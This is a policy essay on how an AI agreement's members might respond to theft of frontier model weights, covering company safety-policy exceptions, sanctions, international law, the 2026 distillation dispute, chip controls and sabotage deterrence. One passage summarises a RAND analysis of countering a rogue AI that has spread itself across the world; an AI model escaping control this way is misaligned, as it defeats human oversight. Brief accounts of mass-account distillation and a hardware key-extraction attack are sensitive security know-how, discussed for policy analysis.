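The American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb shows how a government can react to an outsider's advance when no agreement slows it down. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The bomb's design closely followed that of the American plutonium bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies had described to Soviet intelligence. As with stolen weights, espionage had helped a rival match an earlier American advance.

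The General Advisory Committee, scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, recommended in October 1949 against an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Its members thought the United States could wait because its existing atomic bombs would limit the harm of falling behind and be an adequate reply even if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb. Two of them, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other countries to promise not to develop the weapon, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the promise.

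President Truman decided otherwise on 31 January 1950, a little over four months after announcing the Soviet test. British police arrested Fuchs two days later, so the public argument had been about the Soviet bomb, not the theft. The United States tested a full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a more limited thermonuclear bomb nine months later and a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

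Supporters of Truman's decision can point out that Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb, so the Soviet Union might not have matched American restraint. Critics can reply that the American lead lasted three years at most. Truman had no treaty partner to consult and no agreed limit on how far to go. A member of an AI agreement would have both, but would find it harder to wait, because a rival can improve an AI model without producing anything as easy to detect as a nuclear explosion.

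### What companies do when rivals advance

AI companies have already written something like escalator clauses into their safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

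The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. The company would also acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new version of the policy, the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

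These policies are closer to the 1930 naval clause than to the 1936 one, because each company judges for itself and doesn't have to consult its rivals or return to the old standard by any date. They also deal awkwardly with theft. A state that runs a stolen model in secret hasn't released anything, so OpenAI's exception might not apply. Anthropic's condition depends on its lead, and a company whose best model has just been stolen may no longer have one. The company could argue that it still leads because the thief has the model but not the means to build the next, but it would be under no pressure to do so. Under such a policy, a company's failure to protect its weights could therefore release it from its promise to pause.

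## Sanctions on the thief and its suppliers

Members can also keep their own limits and sanction the thief. Sanctions might deter the next theft, press the thief to give up or limit the model, or reassure members that theft isn't worthwhile. They have a reasonable chance of deterring theft and reassuring members, but very little chance of getting the model back.

### What sanctions can change after a theft

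Suppose the members offer to lift their sanctions once the thief deletes the weights. They would hesitate to lift them even if the thief had deleted everything, because they couldn't rule out a hidden copy. A thief that expects this has little reason to delete anything. Europe's threat to retaliate against the American steel tariffs didn't have this problem, because anyone could see whether the tariffs were still in force.

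Members would do better to demand steps they can check, such as ending sales of access to the model or letting inspectors into the thief's large data centres. Either step would limit what the thief does with the model without requiring proof that the thief has deleted it.

Sanctions deter theft when a government expects to lose more from them than it would gain by stealing. Stealing Grok 4 would save about $490 million in training costs, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a government sees a 50 percent chance that the members will identify it and carry out their threat, the sanctions must cost it more than $980 million to outweigh that saving. If it sees a 10 percent chance, the figure rises to $4.9 billion, or 1 percent of a year's output for a country with a $490 billion economy. These are minimums, since a government may value a frontier model at far more than its training cost.

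Reassuring members is partly a matter of fairness. If a state can refuse to sign, steal the best model and keep trading as before, governments that signed will question why they did. Sanctions make staying outside the agreement less attractive, but the thief still has the model. Sanctions will therefore do little to reassure a member that fears being overtaken unless they also slow the thief down.

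### The instruments

A government can restrict trade with the thief's country or freeze the assets of the people and companies involved. Freezing assets works best on those who keep money abroad or need to do business in dollars. An intelligence service probably does neither under its own name, so companies that run the stolen model or profit from it are more promising targets.

Export blacklists cut an organisation off from particular goods. American companies need a licence to supply anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the restriction can extend to foreign-made products that contain American technology. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* covers a round of about 80 additions in March 2025, including six subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese cloud company that had been on the list since 2023. Subsidiaries often stay unlisted after their parent company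 is added. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites findings that Chinese technology companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of being listed. A US rule extends restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Visa bans are easy to impose, and MIRI lists them among the ways to press chip-rich states to join its proposed agreement. But a ban on the thief's AI researchers could backfire by keeping them at home to work on the stolen model. MIRI also proposes paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for an outsider to hire.

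Members could ban AI services built on the stolen model, much as MIRI proposes banning imports of AI services from countries outside its agreement. The thief would lose customers, but the members' own firms might depend on those services by then. Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* reports that Chinese models have accounted for at least 30 percent of business use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, every week since February. The ban would also do little if the thief published the weights. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the outlet's technology editor argues that you "can't stop software at the border" and should harden your own defences instead.

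Penalties on third parties may be the most useful instrument, because a company that hosts the model or rents out chips often has more to lose than the thief. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes one supplier of this kind, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A host that would ignore a complaint about stolen software might still drop a customer to keep its own access to American chips or banks.

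### What international law allows

International lawyers distinguish between retorsion and countermeasures. Retorsion is unfriendly conduct that breaks no obligation, such as refusing visas or denying export licences, so a state needs no legal justification for it. A countermeasure, such as breaking a trade treaty with the target state, would normally be unlawful and is allowed only if the target has already committed an international wrong.

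The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in 2001. They must be proportionate, and the victim must normally first call on the other state to meet its obligations and offer to negotiate. They must also aim to make that state end the wrong and repair the damage, not to punish it or deter others. After a theft of weights, sanctions are less likely to achieve this permitted aim than to punish or deter. The victim could still demand compensation, since it can at least tell whether it has been paid.

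Whether stealing weights violates international law at all is also unsettled. No general treaty prohibits peacetime espionage, and many governments practise it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of international law and cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the methods used may be. States disagree about which methods are unlawful. France holds that breaking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doesn't accept that sovereignty by itself prohibits such intrusions. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, but the promise was not legally binding, and a state could claim that it took the weights for national security.

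Members should therefore rely mainly on measures that are legal even if the target has done no wrong. Visa bans and export licensing usually qualify. Broad trade bans between members of the World Trade Organization often don't, so a government would have to invoke the organisation's security exception. The Commission also left open whether states other than the victim may take countermeasures. If an outsider stole from an American company, China would have a weaker legal case for countermeasures than the United States would. The UN Security Council could remove the doubt by ordering sanctions, if none of its five permanent members vetoed them.

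If a criminal gang stole the weights without a state's direction, there may be no state to take countermeasures against, but the police can still pursue the gang's members and courts can seize their money.

### The American response to distillation in 2026

No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so the closest current case is the American response to Chinese companies that distilled American models without having the weights.

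In February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed large efforts to extract their models' abilities. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

The government responded in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised that the administration would share information with companies, help them coordinate their defences, and "explore" ways to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department then reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments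 about the three companies and sent a formal message to Beijing.

The day before the memorandum, a House committee voted 43 to 0 (The Lobby, 2026) to approve the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require the government to identify attackers within 180 days of enactment and publish a list of them. Officials would then vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, and the president could choose to freeze their assets. Foreign businesses that supply fraudulent accounts could face the same treatment.

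The bill is a poor fit for theft. Its opening section mentions model weights, but the bill defines an attack in terms of querying a model, so it might not cover a spy who copied the weights from a server. Older laws would probably fit better. Just Security doubts whether model outputs count as trade secrets under a 2022 law on intellectual property, but secret weights seem much more likely to qualify.

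In July, Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its new model, Kimi K3, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations. Moonshot attributed the model's performance to changes in its architecture. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and promised to respond to any substantive harm, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. The ministry also claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports.

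In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published a warning about distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development and said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

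Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 had come out that January. This may be careless drafting, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek is innocent, but repeated mistakes of this kind would make it harder for a government to persuade other countries to join its sanctions.

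The agencies mainly advised companies to defend themselves by detecting suspicious accounts, sharing intelligence and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can quietly send such customers to a weaker model. The owner can make a distiller's answers worse because the distiller keeps querying the owner's model, but a thief who has the weights can run the model without the owner.

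As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have sanctioned or blacklisted any of the six companies for distillation. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the Entity List, but for helping to modernise China's military. In October, two members of Congress introduced a bill on voluntary standards for detecting distillation (The Korea Times, *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern*, 2026). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the April bill and the government to use the Entity List.

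The strongest measure so far is a Commerce Department rule on access to chips. Since 19 November it has restricted overseas data centres that remotely supply large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* had earlier argued for linking the response to distillation with access to chips. But the rule applies to companies by where they are headquartered, so a Chinese company can't escape it by giving up distillation.

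### Whether the companies changed their conduct

There is little sign that the warnings reduced distillation. The State Department named Moonshot in a warning to foreign governments in April. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* dates from June, so if Moonshot did distil Fable 5, it probably did so after that warning. Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to the agencies, although it had been on the Entity List since January 2025. That is weak evidence against blacklisting, because Z.AI was listed for something else and was not promised removal if it stopped distilling.

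The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents found the use of US models to train Chinese ones spreading from research into industry. American officials raised their concerns at talks in Chengdu in July. Their Chinese counterparts said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which is a small sign of caution.

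The restriction on overseas computing may have more effect. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. Zhipu's next model was due in November and is late, and one source thought the rule could delay it into 2027. But the rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly explain the whole delay. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, while the shift to domestic chips makes Chinese companies less vulnerable to such restrictions over time.

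The case shows that threats and public accusations alone achieved little over several months. It is weaker evidence of what actual sanctions would do to a thief.

### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007), the standard study, examined 204 uses of sanctions since the First World War and judged 34 percent of them at least partly successful. The success rate was about 50 percent when the sanctioning state wanted a modest change of policy and about 30 percent for most larger demands. Requiring the thief to give up a frontier model would be a large demand.

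Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, thought even this was far too generous. He accepted only five of the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition, and attributed 18 of the others to the direct or indirect use of force. Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions work alone, but governments often combine them with other pressure. On either count, members shouldn't expect sanctions alone to make a thief surrender something it values highly.

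Both counts leave out states that the threat of sanctions deterred from acting at all. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) looked for this effect in countries' decisions to seek nuclear weapons between 1950 and 2000. After American laws made the threat credible in the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security were less likely to start nuclear programmes. The states that still started them were mostly isolated and had little to lose, and sanctions rarely stopped them. The threat was therefore more effective than the record of imposed sanctions suggests.

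If weight theft follows the same pattern, the threat of sanctions would deter many possible thieves, and those that stole anyway would mostly be states that wouldn't yield to sanctions. An agreement that included both the United States and China could make a broader threat than the one Miller studied, because few countries could do without both of them. However, copying weights can take hours, whereas a nuclear programme takes years and is hard to hide for that long. A thief that expects never to be identified won't fear sanctions.

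Miller's result also matters for how much discretion governments should have over sanctions. Just Security favours optional sanctions, because a president who can delay or withhold them can bargain with them, and recommends raising the pressure in phases. This makes sense if the aim is to get a distiller to stop. But a state deciding whether to steal weights may hope to negotiate its way out of optional sanctions, so a penalty that members have committed to in advance is a better deterrent. Hufbauer and colleagues also warn against tightening sanctions gradually, because that gives the target time to adjust.

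### North Korea

North Korea shows the limits of sanctions, although MIRI cites it as a good example of how the world can treat a country that seeks dangerous technology. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea after its nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them repeatedly. By the end of 2017 they covered most of its exports and capped its oil imports, but North Korea had carried out five more nuclear tests and kept its weapons.

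China accounts for most of North Korea's trade and has never been willing to let the North Korean economy collapse. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea also steals to make up for what it can't earn. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. If North Korea could find a seller, that would buy 48,000 H100s at the MIRI draft's chip price, three times as many as it takes to run a thousand copies of a trillion-parameter model.

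A heavily sanctioned state with skilled hackers would be an obvious suspect after a theft of weights. New sanctions could add little to those it already faces, but members could still sanction its chip suppliers, who have more to lose.

### When the thief is a member's trading partner

Sanctions can also hurt the states that impose them. Suppose that after a theft, restraint is still worth 1.6 a year to each member in the two-member game, and that a member would leave if this value fell below 1.4. If the thief is one member's major trading partner, sanctions might reduce the value by 0.3 for that member, to 1.3. It would then do better to leave if leaving also freed it from the sanctions, and the agreement would end because of the sanctions rather than the theft. A payment of 0.1 a year from the other member would be just enough to prevent this.

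Pakistan's case shows how sanctions can give way to other interests. Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its uranium programme relied on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979, but it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1981 Congress allowed the aid to resume. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

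If China had not joined the agreement, it could be both the thief and a trading partner of the countries imposing sanctions. According to Just Security, China's most consequential retaliation against American sanctions would likely be to restrict exports of critical minerals, for which the United States has few substitutes. American officials would have to weigh that risk against whatever the sanctions might achieve.

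If a member refuses to sanction a thief that is its trading partner, others may suspect that it staged the theft to pass its model to a friendly outsider, even if it only wants to protect its trade. Members could reduce this strain by dividing the sanctions between them. The thief's trading partner might restrict only AI services and computing, while the other member freezes assets and restricts trade more widely. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions work better against friends and close trading partners than against adversaries, so even a narrow threat from its trading partner could influence the thief more than a broad threat from a rival.

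### Offering membership instead

Members could instead invite the thief to join. MIRI's incentives for outsiders include supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters, technical assistance, and help with costs for poorer countries. A thief that accepted would have to declare its large chip clusters and obey the training cap. Nobody would need to prove that it had deleted the weights, because inspectors would be watching the chips it needs to improve the model or run it at scale. It could still misuse a few copies on a small cluster.

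The offer could be cheap. For example, 16,000 H100s would cost about as much as a thief would save by stealing Grok 4 instead of training it. Joining would also close a legal gap, because a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't signed it. A new member could promise not to steal weights, which would make any later theft a clear breach of international law.

North Korea offers some evidence for this approach too. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. International inspectors monitored the freeze until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing enriched uranium and the deal collapsed. The freeze stopped new plutonium production for eight years, which is more than sanctions later achieved. But a state can accept inspections at one site and continue its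 nuclear program at another, as the United States accused North Korea of doing.

One objection is that this rewards theft. If stealing a model brings a better offer, other outsiders will steal one before they negotiate. Members can limit this by offering supervised chips to every outsider before any theft, and by giving a thief worse terms than a state that joined honestly, such as fewer chips for several years. Because the thief would still have the model, its terms would have to be much worse, but not so bad that it had no reason to join.

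## Containing or disabling the stolen model

Sanctions and offers of membership leave the thief to decide whether to change course. Members could instead limit what the thief can do by targeting the copies of the weights, the chips that run them, or the thief's programme to build a better model. The chips are the best target because partial success against them is still useful, and members can roughly measure how far they have succeeded.

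### Destroying the copies

Containment succeeds only if no copy remains outside the owner's control. Suppose the thief has ten copies, and members have a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. Their chance of destroying all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Otherwise, at least one copy survives, and the thief can restore the others from it within hours.

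| Copies | Chance of destroying all, at 50% each | At 90% each | At 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | Almost none | 12% | 82% |

A thief can go from ten copies to twenty for little more than the price of ten hard drives. To keep a 90 percent chance of success against every copy, members would then have to raise their chance of success against each one from about 99 percent to 99.5 percent.

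The calculation assumes that finding one copy doesn't help members find the others. An informer who knew every location would improve their chances a lot. But members might also overlook a copy, and a 20 percent chance of that would lower their chance of success from 35 percent to 28 percent. A second attempt would probably go worse, since the thief would know that somebody was hunting for the copies.

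Members also couldn't tell whether they had succeeded, because they wouldn't know how many copies had been made. Anyone with a copy on a drive that members had missed could run the model again.

Takedowns do little to contain a model once its weights are public, as the best-known leak shows. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted them, but people kept sharing the model and building on it. Takedowns can still keep a stolen model away from casual users for as long as the main platforms keep looking for it, but they don't affect a state that keeps its copy private.

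If the thief published the weights, there would be too many copies to hunt down one by one. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, considers a harder version of this problem, in which a hostile AI has spread itself around the world. He examines three drastic measures that the United States might take alone:

- Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 of them. Nobody knows how much equipment inside buildings would survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.
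- Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses would disrupt the internet. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need them at all.
- Specialised AI tools might hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. These remain speculative and could themselves get out of control.

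Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable. They are even less suited to stolen weights, because a copy on a disconnected hard drive doesn't depend on the internet and no hunting program can reach it. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but thinks they would probably work better when the targets are known. A thief running the model at scale would give defenders such a target.

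### Limiting the chips

A thief that keeps even one copy of the stolen weights still has the whole model. Taking away some of its chips reduces its computing power proportionally, and the thief can't replace them by duplicating the chips it has left. Few countries can manufacture advanced chips.

Members need to reduce the thief's computing power only far enough that restraint is still worth keeping. In the two-member game, members stay in the agreement if restraint is worth at least 1.4 a year. If a theft cut that value from 3 to 1.2, containment would have to recover only 0.2 of the 1.8 lost.

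Taking away chips also delays the thief. In the earlier example, a thief with 1,600 H100s needed a little over four years of algorithmic progress before it could train a model well beyond Grok 4. With 160 chips it would need about six, so removing 90 percent of its chips would delay it by about two years. Removing half would delay it by less than eight months. If the stolen model doubled the speed of the thief's research, these delays would be half as long. They also depend on the thief being unable to replace the chips. If it could buy new ones within six months, members would gain little more than those six months.

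Members can track the thief's chips more easily than copies of the weights, though far from exactly, by comparing sales records, satellite images and electricity use. They would probably notice 16,000 chips at one site but would probably miss the 16 needed to run a single copy. Containment can therefore limit the scale at which the thief uses the model, but it can't prevent every misuse.

**Export controls** keep an outsider's stock of chips from growing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, they could run 8,750 copies of a trillion-parameter model. China is especially hard to keep chips from because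 it has a large technology industry and money to spend, but most other outsiders would need far fewer chips to make good use of a stolen model.

Export controls that begin after a theft also leave the thief with the chips it already has. Suppose an outsider owns 16,000 H100s, can't buy any more, and loses 5 percent of them to breakdowns each year. After ten years it would still have about 9,600, enough to run 600 copies of the model. Members would therefore do better to restrict exports before a theft. An agreement led by the United States and China could do this more thoroughly than the United States can alone, because China could also withhold the chips its own companies make.

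**Checks on cloud customers** apply to rented chips, which are easier to take back because they never leave the provider's building. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. A provider that does this learns who is paying and how much computing they use, but not necessarily which model they run. At an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour per chip, 16 H100s cost about $350,000 a year, so their renter would look like an ordinary small company. Renting 16,000 would cost about $350 million, and a provider would want to know who was spending that. A thief could divide the order among shell companies or use a provider in a country that doesn't require checks. Customer checks are therefore only as good as those of the least careful large provider, but they can allow a provider to cut off a known customer within hours.

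### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Owners could make a stolen copy less useful by encrypting the weights beforehand and releasing the key only to chips that prove they are running approved software. A thief who copies the encrypted file from storage then cannot use it without also obtaining the key. Nvidia's H100 already supports a version of this, called confidential computing.

The technology is commercially available, but it isn't yet secure against everyone who might want frontier weights. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They could use those keys to undermine Nvidia's protections too. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an insider might have but a remote hacker wouldn't.

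*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering the model so that it works properly only on chips with particular characteristics, or so that it is hard to compress to run on cheaper ones. Clifford and colleagues aim to make unauthorised use inconvenient, and accept that somebody could get around the lock by substantially adjusting the model. The inconvenience may put off a small company, but a state that had just acquired a frontier model would probably make the effort.

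Neither method helps once the thief has a usable copy, because the thief can store that copy without the protection. Members might still be able to control the chips that run it. Scher and colleagues suggest that future chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. They offer these ideas to discourage members from withdrawing, but if chips sold to outsiders also needed approval, members could withhold it to shut down a thief's chips.

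Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so their draft relies on on-site inspectors until something better exists. Buyers may also refuse chips with built-in remote monitoring. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had any and argued that adding kill switches would be dangerous.

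### Disrupting the thief's programme

Members might go further and try to stop the thief from building a successor. This would succeed if the thief made no significant progress, but members would find that hard to check because the progress might be a better algorithm known to only a dozen people. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best evidence of how long such disruption lasts and how the target reacts.

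On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq had no organised weapons programme at the time. The attack prompted Saddam Hussein to start a secret one. It had to take a slower technical route and was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on the programme and later defected, claimed that its staff had grown from 400 to 7,000, though other Iraqi scientists dispute much of what he has said.

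Defenders of the raid argue that Iraq might otherwise have had a bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that French staff and international inspectors would have been watching it. The programme stopped because Iraq lost the 1991 war and had to let inspectors in to dismantle what was left.

Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges there around the end of 2009. In 2012 David Sanger of *The New York Times* reported that internal American estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were more sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka (2013) argued in the *RUSI Journal* that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during that period, and that the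 attack may even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses it could fix. One of the most sophisticated cyberattacks known may therefore have delayed the programme by as much as two years or hardly at all.

Estimates of how long the June 2025 strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary just as much. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites over 12 days, and the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. An early American intelligence assessment, which was leaked, suggested a delay of months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, while President Trump claimed the programme had been "obliterated".

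The damage to buildings has lasted. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But some of that damage dates from a second war, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026.

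The strikes also ended most of the inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear program. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. By November 2026, it could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. It had also lost track of nearly 8,600 kilograms of less enriched material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but could not enter other facilities. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that these include an enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never inspected.

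Bombing therefore worked fairly well against large facilities and badly against material that Iran could move, such as uranium. Data centres resemble the facilities. Stolen weights are even harder to destroy than the uranium, because a thief can copy them as well as move them.

Iran's explanation for refusing inspections is also a warning for an AI agreement. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, and military action has twice followed findings by the IAEA. It says inspectors can't return to the damaged sites until the war has ended for good. If members of an AI agreement bombed someone's chip clusters and invited a thief to join a year later, the thief might fear that declaring its own clusters would give them a list of targets.

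### What Article XII permits

Article XII of the MIRI draft sets rules for "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI development, seizing chip clusters, and military attacks on hardware or facilities. A state may take them when there is "credible evidence" that somebody is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in violation of the agreement's limits, or is about to. This applies to both members and non-members. Theft alone therefore isn't enough, though further training of the stolen model might be.

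Except in emergencies, members must first try milder steps, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate. Members must limit harm to civilians where practical and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

As soon as security allows, the attacker must publish a statement explaining the attack's purpose, the activities and assets it targets, and the conditions under which it will stop. The attack ends once the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has ceased, the target verifiably gives up or destroys its chip clusters, or the attacker decides that the threat has passed. None of these conditions requires proof that the thief has deleted the weights.

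Members also promise not to treat a protective action as a provocation or retaliate against it. A member doesn't need permission to attack, but the Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards and can penalise the member if it acted unnecessarily or disproportionately. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each presumably block a finding against itself. The version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website requires the council to report its review to all members, which would at least embarrass an attacker that had gone too far.

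A non-member has made no such promise, so it can answer a protective action with cyberattacks or missiles of its own without breaking the agreement, and its allies outside the agreement can help. The article reduces the chance that members will fight each other over an attack on the thief, but not the chance that they will fight the thief.

### Whether self-defence covers an attack

The draft justifies protective actions as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and claims self-defence may require acting pre-emptively. Article 51 protects a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think the right also covers an attack that is about to happen, but they interpret this extension narrowly. Copying a file isn't an armed attack, and an attack isn't imminent when the thief may need years to build a better model.

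Members could argue that superintelligence would arrive too suddenly for anyone to wait until the danger was imminent. Israel made a similar argument to justify bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

Writing a broader right into their own treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because the Charter prevails over other agreements between UN members. If an attack were unlawful and serious enough, Article 51 would protect the thief's right to respond. The safest course would be for the Security Council to authorise force. The United States and China hold two of the five vetoes, so an agreement between them would remove the most obvious obstacle. Russia, Britain or France could still veto the authorisation.

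Cyberattacks are harder to classify. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) classifies Stuxnet as a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but reports disagreement about whether it was an armed attack. Deleting files would probably not count as a use of force, though some governments would still consider it a violation of their sovereignty. If the thief is a criminal gang in a cooperative country, members may not need these arguments, since the local police can seize the machines.

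### Threatening sabotage in advance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race from starting. If every great power expected its rivals to disable any project that came close to superintelligence, none would have much reason to begin one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their plan, sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to bombing data centres. To keep this stable, they want states to agree on the steps of escalation beforehand, build data centres away from cities and be more open about their projects. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states rather than rely on deterring them.

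Critics doubt that the threat would work as intended:

- MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the limits states must not cross are unclear and hard to monitor. It also questions whether sabotage could really stop a rival's progress, and expects the enormous stakes to make states' calculations volatile.
- AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that states would have to see how far their rivals had got, which is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit.
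- *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security might make sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage. If so, the practical choice is whether to make those threats more predictable. MIRI agrees that states would respond, so the two sides mainly disagree about whether anything short of a treaty can make the threats stable.

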